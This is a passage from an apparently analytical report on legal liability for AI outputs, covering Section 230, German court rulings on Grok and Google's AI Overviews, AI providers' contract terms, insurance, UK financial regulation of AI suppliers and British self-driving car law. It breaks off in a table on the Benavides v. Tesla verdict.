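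No federal appeals court appears to have decided that question yet. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond choosing or organising other people's content and would not be protected, but his remark is not binding. OpenAI won the best-known libel case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025 without relying on Section 230. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won because the journalist had not believed the claim, Walters had not shown that the company was careless or that he had suffered any loss, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

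Appeals courts already disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms when they recommend other people's posts. In 2024 one court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it from a claim over a "blackout challenge" video shown to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting the challenge. In 2025 another held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise a murderer. If a recommendation can be a platform's own speech, then text written by the platform's model surely is too. Even a court that protects recommendations could hold a company responsible for what its model wrote, because there may be no other speaker.

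X might also argue that the Grok account's posts are xAI's content. Section 230 protects X from liability for information from "another" provider, and xAI is legally a separate company, so X could claim the same protection it has for any user's posts. A court would have good reason to disregard the companies' legal separation, because X built the Grok account into its network, but the statute does not explicitly address this.

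### German courts: whose words are they?

German judges have gone further, beginning with Grok. On 6 August 2025 the Grok account told an X user that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied taking any. In September the Hamburg Regional Court banned the statement (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held the account's operator responsible because the operator had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on the account, and it gave no weight to an AI having written them. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* identifies the operator as xAI. The ruling is short, and xAI had offered no evidence on the funding, so it offers other courts little guidance on contested cases.

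A Munich court gave fuller reasons in May 2026. Two related publishing companies had found that a Google search for their online shop's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its links. The overview began with "Yes", described the business as known for dubious practices, and tied it to subscription traps run by unrelated companies. One of its sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

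Google argued that it was still only a search engine, which under German case law has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. The court, LG München I (2026), rejected this for several reasons:

- The overview was in its own words and had its own structure, including advice on what to do, and it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google could check an overview by comparing it with those pages, whereas it cannot investigate everything on the websites it links to.
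- People can use the internet perfectly well without AI summaries, so stricter rules would not threaten search itself.
- The websites had never made the false claims, so the publishers could not sue them. If Google also escaped, the publishers would have no adequate remedy.

The court also rejected the argument that users know to check AI answers against the links. A newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and a summary that everyone had to verify would be of little use. Because the overview was Google's own content, the DSA's protection for hosts did not apply.

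Both principles appear in the court's explanation of why the words belong to Google. It held that Google must accept the AI's results as its own because it introduced the AI and offers it to users, which is outcome-based reasoning. It added that only Google can influence the service and its algorithms, which concerns capacity. Both reasons lead to Google because it develops the model, builds the product and shows the answer. If a small search company had bought its summaries from a foundation model developer, the first reason would lead to the search company and the second mainly to the developer.

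The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it awarded no damages. German law allows such an order without proof of fault. The court also did not decide whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through an online form, and Google had not compared the text with its sources. Google says its overviews are meant to "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judgment is not final and that Google plans to appeal.

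Whether responsibility begins with a complaint matters a great deal at Google's scale. Schneier combines tests that found errors in about 10 per cent of overviews with Google's 5 trillion searches a year to estimate 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That estimate is too high because many searches show no overview, and most of the errors defame nobody. Even so, no company could have people check that many answers in advance. It could check the ones that people complain about, though a small business may already have been harmed by then.

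Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court, LG Berlin II (2026), took a very different view of the same product. It rejected a perfume company's claim that Google's AI tools wrongly listed cheap imitations of its trademarked scents, reasoning that Google neither steers the content of the summaries nor makes them look like its own advertising. In the court's view, Google merely creates the technical conditions for showing what third parties have written.

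The rulings conflict partly because of the law at issue. A trademark claim requires the defendant to use the mark in its own commercial communication, and summarizing other companies' advertising arguably does not count. The Berlin overviews also reported comparisons that appeared on the linked websites, while the Munich overview invented a connection. But the courts also disagree on the factual question of whether Google controls what its AI writes. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds the Berlin approach closer to the practical reality of AI search and warns that the Munich approach could encourage overly restrictive moderation. The Munich court seems right about control, because although Google cannot predict each sentence, it decides how the system works, which sources it may use and whether a given search gets a summary.

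### When the content really does come from a user

The EU's Court of Justice has also weakened hosts' protection for content that users post. In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, an unknown person had posted a false advertisement for sexual services on a Romanian classified-ads website, using a woman's photographs and telephone number. The website removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The company had done everything the usual rule for hosts required.

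The Court held that, under data protection law, the website was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, jointly with the advertiser, because it helped decide how and why the data became public. Among other things, it let people advertise anonymously, and its terms gave it the right to copy and distribute the advertisements for its own purposes. Before publishing, the operator must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. The Court ruled that the protection for hosts does not excuse an operator from any of these duties.

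The Product Liability Directive makes marketplaces liable only as a last resort, but *Russmedia* gives the website operator duties before any harm occurs, whether or not the victim can find the person who placed the advertisement. These duties rest on the operator's ability to prevent harm, since only the operator and the advertiser could have stopped publication.

For Grok's images, the reasoning should apply more easily to xAI than it did to the Romanian website. xAI's own model processes the woman's photograph and produces the sexual content, so it can hardly claim that it only stores what others send. X's position is less certain when a user uploads an image made elsewhere. The case concerned classified advertisements, and if it were extended to social networks, X would have to check before publication whether the person in a sexual image is the one posting it or has agreed to it. That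 would stop many deepfakes, but X would have to learn who its users are, which would burden people who post anonymously for good reasons.

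## Model providers' contracts: who accepts responsibility in writing

The Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own words. When a developer rents its model to another firm, their contract can settle whose words the outputs are. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that build on its Claude models, the customer "owns its Outputs". OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has the same rule. Customers can use the text as their own, but both contracts leave them with most of the risk that it is wrong.

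### What four providers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models over the internet, as Google Cloud does with Gemini. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) covers models whose weights anyone can download for free. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer OpenAI agreement, dated 1 January 2026, with the same cap on damages. It dates Anthropic's terms to June 2025.

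| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the outputs | Customer, including whether a human should review them | Customer, "solely responsible" for their use | Customer; outputs may be "inaccurate or offensive" | User, who assumes all risks |
| Promises about quality | None; "as is" | Service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | Not designed to meet customers' legal obligations | None; "as is" |
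| Outside claims the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Outside claims the customer covers | Those over inputs or forbidden uses | Those over its application, inputs, outputs or breaches | Set by the main cloud agreement | Any arising from its use or distribution |
| Limit on damages | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Set by the main cloud agreement; usually $25,000 at most for preview products | No set sum; excludes lost profits and indirect losses |

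An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party to the contract. Three of these providers might pay if a novelist sues the integrator because its assistant reproduced her book, but none will pay if the patient on warfarin sues the integrator over the reply about ibuprofen.

Even the copyright promise has large exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, do not cover outputs that the customer modified or used with other companies' products. Read literally, this exception applies to almost every integrator. Anthropic's similar exception applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

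The indemnities customers give are sometimes much broader. An OpenAI customer must cover claims related to its application or to "Customer Content", which includes the model's outputs. If the patient sued OpenAI directly, OpenAI could ask the integrator to pay for its defence and any damages. Anthropic asks for less, and its customers owe nothing to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law, but they must cover claims related to inputs, which include the patient's question.

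Two of the providers also restrict medical use. Google Cloud forbids customers from using its generative AI for clinical purposes or as a substitute for professional medical advice, but allows scheduling. The clinic's assistant would comply when booking appointments but could break the terms by answering a question about painkillers. OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although it also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, whose users must verify its output.

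Customers accept even more responsibility for agents. Google Cloud makes them "solely responsible" for what an AI agent does. It also excludes an agent's actions from "Generated Output", so the copyright indemnity for outputs doesn't cover them. OpenAI similarly makes users responsible for its agents' actions and for providing suitable oversight, so a firm that buys an agent to avoid supervising a task may still be contractually required to supervise it.

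### The powers providers keep

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud sell access to their models and accept little of the risk, but they keep a good deal of control. OpenAI can use customers' inputs and outputs to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It can also suspend a customer to stop a "Security Emergency", which includes use that could reasonably create a "credible risk of harm". Anthropic can require a customer to help verify how it uses the service, and can suspend access if it reasonably believes that someone has broken its rules. Anthropic owes nothing for losses that a suspension causes. Google Cloud can act immediately if it merely suspects that a customer has, for example, built a service for children.

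These clauses allow the provider to act but do not require it to. If a provider noticed hundreds of patients asking one assistant about blood thinners, it could cut off the integrator, warn it or do nothing, and none of these would break a promise to the integrator.

Providers can also change the product. OpenAI may update its services periodically and must notify customers only if an update materially reduces functionality. An update that improved the model's coding but made it worse at identifying drug interactions might not require notice.

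The integrator writes the assistant's instructions and decides whether to add a filter, so these contracts can fairly make it pay for harm caused by leaving the filter out. It is much harder to justify making it pay for harm caused by an update it did not choose and may not know about. The Product Liability Directive treats the ability to update a product as a reason to keep its maker liable to victims, and these contracts cannot change that liability.

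Meta has much less control over Llama. It can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks the terms and require them to delete the model, but it cannot remove the copies itself. Users also pay nothing, so it is reasonable for Meta to promise little. The requirement that users indemnify Meta is harder to defend, because it covers any third-party claim related to their use or distribution of the model, including one over a fault that Meta introduced in training.

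Meta's newer terms are more generous. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the company released this open model in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 also disclaims warranties and most liability, but it does not restrict what people use the model for or require every user to indemnify the developer.

### A $60,000 customer and a $2 million loss

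Suppose the integrator pays a developer $60,000 a year, and a faulty update to the model leads to serious bleeding in several patients. The integrator settles with them for $2 million. If the contract caps damages at twelve months' fees, the most it can recover from the developer is

$60,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 3 per cent

of its loss, leaving it with $1.94 million to find. A customer that had joined two months earlier and paid $10,000 could recover at most half of one per cent.

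The integrator may well get less than the cap. It must first show that the developer broke a promise or a legal duty, and the developer promised nothing about accuracy. The developer could also argue that payments to patients are consequential losses, meaning those that follow indirectly from the fault. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude such losses and cap their total liability, although OpenAI makes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. California law, which governs both companies' contracts with American customers, does not let a firm limit its liability for wilful injury.

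The patients might instead sue the developer and win the same $2 million. Under an indemnity like OpenAI's, the developer could then claim all of it from the integrator, because neither company's cap applies to indemnities. That claim might fail, because California courts often refuse to read a general indemnity as covering a firm's own active negligence. The results below assume the developer can enforce the indemnity.

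| Whom the patients sue | Integrator finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator, which can pay in full | At least $1.94 million | At most $60,000 |
| The developer, and the integrator can repay it | $2 million | Nothing |
| The developer, and the integrator has only $500,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

The last row shows that an indemnity from a small company may offer little protection, because the company may be unable to pay. To rely on one, a developer has to check whether the customer has money or insurance, and a standard click-through contract involves no such check.

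### The patient is not a party

A contract binds only the parties to it, so the developer cannot use the cap against the patient. OpenAI states that its agreement gives no third party a right to sue, so she cannot enforce any promise in it either. She may have accepted the clinic's website terms, but many legal systems limit their effect. In Britain, for example, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

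*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how this works when a customer relies on a company's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

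Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

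Both principles make Air Canada answerable in this case. It presented the chatbot to the public as part of its own service, and it could have tested the chatbot's answers against its own policy. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not discuss whether another company supplied the chatbot. A supplier's contract would have mattered only if Air Canada had later asked the supplier to reimburse it.

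The ruling also suggests that warnings offer limited protection. Anthropic requires customers to tell their users that factual statements in outputs need to be checked independently. Such a warning helped OpenAI defeat a libel claim in *Walters*, but neither the Canadian tribunal nor the Munich court accepted that people must verify an answer just because they can.

### Why engineers look elsewhere in the chain

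David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, open-source projects and universities for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), and found a similar division of responsibility. Under responsible AI guidelines, engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought this was outside their job, power or competence, and that it belonged to the next or previous person in the chain.

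Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to building software in modules and partly to commercial habits such as concentrating on what the customer asked for. Each engineer can therefore give a sensible reason for not examining the harm, but the result may be that nobody does.

Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and they did not test whether contracts cause them. Providers' terms would still make the attitudes easier to hold. An engineer at the developer can point to the clause that requires customers to evaluate the outputs, and an engineer at the integrator can reply that nobody there can inspect the model.

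Widder and Nafus doubt the value of guidelines that assume one person can see and control a whole system. They suggest that engineers start with their obligations to the people they deal with directly. Contracts could support this by requiring a developer to announce changes to its model and an integrator to pass on complaints. Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require written agreements for high-risk systems, and these could include such terms.

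### The case for leaving it to the parties

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs little, firms will move a risk to whoever can deal with it most cheaply, whichever firm the law first assigns it to. This is the best argument for respecting the contracts. The developer and the integrator know far more about their businesses than a legislator does and can set a price for any risk one of them takes on.

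Suppose the integrator has a 1 per cent chance each year of the $2 million loss, an expected cost of $20,000. A developer that accepted this risk would have to raise the $60,000 bill by a third. Now suppose a filter would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, and the expected cost to $2,000. An integrator that bears the risk has reason to pay up to $18,000 a year for the filter, but one with full cover from the developer has little reason to buy it. The developer also can't easily tell which customers have filters, so it would end up charging careful customers for the losses of careless ones.

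The copyright indemnities show that contracts can also move risk towards the provider. In the last four months of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would cover business customers against copyright claims over AI outputs, though no statute required them to. Businesses were worried about lawsuits over training data, which only the developers had chosen. The risk would fall in roughly the same place under capacity-based accountability, and competition moved it there within months. The same companies have made no comparable promise about physical injury, perhaps because injuries depend more on what customers do with a model.

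Only customers that providers are afraid to lose can bargain on this scale. A small integrator accepts the standard terms or goes without the model. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's agreement exempts existing order forms signed by both sides from most updates to its terms, but it does not exempt orders placed through an automated page. Banks can press for more because their regulators require certain terms in outsourcing contracts.

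Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, which gives some protection to a customer that had no say in the wording. Under Anthropic's terms, "neither party" counts as the drafter, a clause that is especially hard to reconcile with the idea of a negotiated bargain.

The integrator also needs information to price the risk, and the developer has most of it. OpenAI will give customers independent audit reports on its security, but its agreement promises no such reports on how often the model gets medical questions wrong. An integrator can run its own tests but would have to repeat them after every update.

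### Insurers and the risk that everyone shares

The cap would matter much less if the integrator could insure against the $2 million loss. Businesses usually rely on general liability insurance to cover injuries caused by their products. But Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, has produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can use from January 2026. One of them removes cover for bodily injury arising from generative AI, which would include the warfarin patient's claim.

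In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans to use its exclusions for now. Neither Verisk's forms nor these requests show how many businesses have lost cover, because insurers can choose whether to add an exclusion and customers can shop around.

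Some insurers have moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for claims over AI tools that underperform. The policy pays if a tool does worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. It would therefore help an integrator whose assistant got worse after an update, but not one whose assistant had always made the same rare mistake about ibuprofen.

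Insurers' main difficulty is that many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 integrators, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a $2 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, costing $20 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. If all 1,000 rent the same model and one faulty update would harm all their users at once, the average cost is still $20 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $2 billion. Few insurers could survive that loss without far more capital or a strict limit on what they pay.

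The developer can best reduce this shared risk, since it can test an update before release and give it to a few customers first. It would also lose a great deal of business after such a failure, which gives it some incentive to be careful. But if each of the 1,000 contracts capped damages at $60,000, the developer would owe its customers at most $60 million of their $2 billion loss.

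## UK banks and self-driving cars: naming one answerable firm in advance

Standard contracts let a developer pass most of the risk of a bad update to a customer with little power to refuse. A legislature can instead decide in advance which firm has to answer to regulators and the public. British law does this for banks and for self-driving cars, but the answerable firms are at opposite ends of the supply chain. A bank answers for the AI it uses, even if it bought it from somebody else. For a self-driving car, the answerable firm will usually be the one that made the driving system, and the law largely excuses the person in the driving seat.

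### The bank answers for its suppliers' AI

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, regulates largely by results. Its Principles for Businesses are short, general statements. The newest, which underlies the "Consumer Duty", requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If a bank's chat assistant misstates the charge for repaying a mortgage early, the bank has to answer for the effect on its customers, whether the wrong figure came from an employee, from software the bank wrote or from a model it rents.

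Under another rule, a bank that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations, and its senior staff cannot pass their own responsibility to the supplier. Reed and colleagues explain that the bank must also ensure that its supplier cooperates with the regulator, discloses developments that could seriously affect its service, and gives the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. The rule gives even a small bank some bargaining power that the clinic lacks, because a supplier that rejects these terms cannot easily sell to any bank. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making such promises about agents, because agents' unwanted actions are hard to predict.

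A customer can complain to the bank without knowing who built the assistant. If the bank rejects her complaint, she can take it free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if she accepts it. She cannot sue the bank for breaching the Consumer Duty itself, because the FCA decided not to create that right.

Under the Senior Managers Regime, individuals answer too. Each important area of a bank has a named manager, approved by the regulators, with a written statement of responsibilities. No post is dedicated to AI, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects that in many firms the focus will fall on the head of operations, who normally runs the technology. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, gives a good reason for making responsibility personal. A firm rushing to adopt AI might treat fines as a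 cost of doing business, but a manager whose own career is at stake is less likely to.

However, a senior manager answers only for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach, and the regulator has to prove the failure. TSB's case shows how this works with a supplier. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform built by Sabis, a technology company in the same group that relied on dozens of subcontractors. The platform failed and many customers could not use their accounts. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and in 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had accepted Sabis's assurances that it was ready when he could have checked that the bank had enough evidence about the subcontractors.

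### How a duty to achieve results becomes a duty of diligence

On paper, a duty to deliver an outcome avoids most of the problems AI causes for negligence law, because nobody has to decide whether the bank could have foreseen the error. Reed and colleagues argue that in practice such duties soften in two ways. First, regulators publish guidance, and they often state or imply in their enforcement policies that a firm that followed it will only have to put things right for the future. Second, regulators expect firms to control risk through governance, meaning risk assessments, safeguards and monitoring. Governance can reduce failures but not eliminate them, so a regulator finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. The result is a standard of "due diligence", which Reed and colleagues place above reasonable care but well below an absolute duty.

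They base this conclusion on rules and policies, not on a count of how often regulators have excused diligent firms. But the FCA's rulebook supports it, because it interprets the Consumer Duty by the standard reasonably expected of a prudent firm in the same business, so some of the softening is in the rule itself. The TSB fines are also consistent with the conclusion, since the regulators penalised poor planning and oversight, not just the platform's breakdown. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). These examples help firms that want to behave well, but a firm can also cite them in its defence after a failure.

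The softening affects penalties more than compensation. The ombudsman can tell the bank to repay a customer who received a wrong figure, even if the FCA sees no reason to fine it. That seems fair, because a bank that tested its assistant properly does not deserve punishment for one bad answer, but its customer should not bear the loss.

Diligence can also increase a firm's legal risk. Reed and colleagues point out that bias a bank finds through monitoring for the FCA may also be evidence of a breach of data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

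Microsoft funded the paper, though Reed and colleagues take responsibility for its views. The company sells cloud services and AI to banks, so it has an interest in how far regulation reaches suppliers. The paper's main recommendation, to bring suppliers within their customers' regulatory systems, does not obviously favour Microsoft. The warning about overlapping national rules and the suggestion that AI providers' own staff might analyse systemic risks, because regulators may lack the expertise, suit a large supplier better.

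### Why regulators went upstream

Holding the bank responsible works less well when the bank cannot check what it buys. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 financial firms in 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the firms' AI systems, but 53 per cent of those the firms rated highly material, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these systems deeply, and 81 per cent relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. The figures are rough because about a hundred firms completed the full questionnaire, and they were describing themselves. They still suggest that most banks rely on their AI suppliers' assurances, as Abarca did with Sabis.

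Many banks also depend on the same suppliers. The three largest suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. A careful bank can keep its own backup, but it can't stop a cloud company's failure from halting payments across the country. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that this dependence could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw the suppliers directly, a finding that HM Treasury (2024) gives as the origin of the government's response. In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury power to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

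The rules took effect in January 2025 but did not apply to any firm until the Treasury designated it, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In early 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate both AI and cloud providers, as FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports. The committee also wanted regulators to run AI-specific stress tests. The Treasury made its first four designations in July and five more on 17 November, listed in Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

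| Designated in 2026 | Main service to finance | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (July) | Cloud computing | All three groups develop models and sell access to them |
| Oracle (July) | Cloud computing and databases | Sells access mainly to other companies' models |
| BlackRock and Bloomberg (November) | Investment software; market data | Not a main business |
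| Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (November) | Payments; processing of trades | Not a main business |

No company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do develop models, but the regulators oversee only the services on which the financial system depends. The government's July press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, does not specify whether access to models is one of them. If it is, a bank might benefit from the regulators' oversight when it rents a model through a designated cloud company but would not if it rented the same model from its developer, which would be an odd distinction. Mills notes that the regime is not limited to particular technologies, so the Treasury can add model developers that meet the criteria. Reed and colleagues expect all the major developers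 to become candidates once banks rely on them heavily.

A designated supplier has to assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe disruption and rehearse its response to incidents. These duties are based on capacity, because only the supplier can make its own systems resilient. The supplier does not become answerable to a bank's customers, and the banks keep all their existing responsibilities, including due diligence, risk management and contingency planning (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). The three regulators are still deciding how to recover the cost of this oversight and have asked for views by 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

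The regime's main limit is that it covers only disruption. A model that gives thousands of people bad mortgage advice does not count as a failure if it runs without interruption. Mills raises a similar problem with lending. If many banks use similar models to judge borrowers, they may all stop lending to the same group of customers at once, even though every model is working normally.

The EU began overseeing technology suppliers earlier. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and in November 2025 European regulators designated 19 suppliers as critical. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* reports that they include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. Again, none is a company devoted to AI models. As in Britain, financial firms remain fully responsible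 for meeting their own obligations. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Their reach over American parent companies is less certain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, note that the European list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

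Mills concludes that the British framework is sound but will come under strain as AI does more of the work. The review describes five levels of autonomy by what the human does. At the first three, a person uses the AI as a tool, works alongside it or decides on its recommendations, and the Senior Managers Regime works well. At the fourth, the person approves actions that the AI has prepared, and oversight becomes harder. At the fifth, the AI acts within set limits while the person watches. The bank's manager is still responsible but may struggle to show meaningful control. Few firms have reached this level. Although 80 per cent of those that completed the full survey had deployed agents, only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy.

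The other difficulty is at the edge of the regulated sector. About 26 per cent of people in the FCA's consumer research trusted general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realised that the usual routes to redress would not apply. Someone who follows bad advice from a general chatbot probably can't go to the ombudsman, as they could if the advice came from a bank. The FCA is due to review this boundary within three to six months of the July report, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mills has also suggested reviewing whether general-purpose models themselves need regulation.

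### On the road, the firm that vouches for the car answers

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, moves responsibility for the driving to a company because the user has much less control than a bank does. Someone who buys a self-driving car cannot test its software, and buys it in order to stop watching the road.

The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. It must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Reed and colleagues similarly propose that AI in other regulated work should perform at least as well as a person would. This standard is easier to apply to driving, where crashes and traffic offences provide some measure of performance, than to pensions advice.

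Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity". This can be the carmaker, the software developer or another firm closely involved, so the companies in the chain can settle among themselves which of them to put forward. The regulator then has to be satisfied that the firm:

- is of good repute;
- is of good financial standing;
- can competently carry out its duties under the scheme.

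From then on, the entity is responsible for making sure the car still meets the self-driving test, including after software updates. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can order the entity to correct the fault or make amends, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime.

This is outcome-based accountability, since one firm volunteers to answer for how the car drives. But the tests of competence and finances mean that only a capable firm can volunteer. They put into law Honoré's requirement of a general ability to succeed at the activity.

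While the car is driving itself, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and gives them immunity from criminal offences that arise from the way it drives. They still need to be qualified and fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car meets a situation it cannot handle, it issues a "transition demand", and once a set period ends the person loses the immunity, whether or not they have taken the wheel.

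The immunity directly addresses Elish's worry that human operators absorb the blame for machines, but the transition demand could bring part of the problem back. A passenger watching a film needs time to look up, understand the traffic and act. If the period is too short, that person will take the legal blame for a crash that only the car could have avoided. The Act requires the demand to be noticeable and to leave enough time, but how well this protects passengers will depend largely on how many seconds the detailed rules allow.

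A robotaxi has nobody to take over, so the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. That operator has to pass the same kinds of test as the self-driving entity. For robotaxis, the law therefore names both the deployer and the maker, each for a different task.

### The insurer pays first

The 2024 Act sets out who answers to the regulator. Compensation is covered mainly by an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer is liable to the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover what it paid from whoever else was legally responsible.

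Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist after a faulty update, and her damages come to £2 million. The insurer pays her the full amount, or £1.5 million if a court finds that she was a quarter to blame. It can then sue the carmaker or the software developer. The cyclist doesn't have to find out which firm wrote the update, and companies that can afford expert witnesses argue over the engineering.

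The insurer's own claim may be difficult, because the 2018 Act does not make the self-driving entity liable for every crash. The insurer has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground under ordinary law. Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software. If insurers cannot recover, they will bear the cost of bad driving systems and pass it on to motorists through premiums. Higher premiums for car models that crash more often would still put some pressure on makers, but less than a bill for each accident would.

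The law also lets the insurer refuse to pay an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety. The insurer must still compensate other people, and may then recover the money from the owner. Someone who lets the car drive itself when doing so is plainly inappropriate cannot claim for an accident caused wholly by that decision.

The self-driving scheme does not appear to have been tested by a real accident yet. Under the timetable the government set in 2025, permits for small pilot passenger services are due to be available from spring 2026, and the full scheme is due to operate from the second half of 2027. The government still has to complete much of the detail in secondary legislation, including how it will assess good financial standing. The case for the British approach to self-driving cars therefore rests on its design,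 whereas the regime for banks has operated for years.

### A Florida jury divides the fault afterwards

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Miami, shows what can happen when no law has named a firm in advance. One evening in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while pressing the accelerator. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

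McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and their case against Tesla went to trial in 2025. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, did too little to keep drivers attentive and oversold what the system could do. Tesla replied that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator and had accepted responsibility. On 1 August the jury found Tesla liable for a defective design and for failing to warn, and divided the fault between Tesla and McGee.

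| | Share of fault | Share of the $129 million compensation |
|---|---|---|
| George McGee | 67% | $86.4 million |
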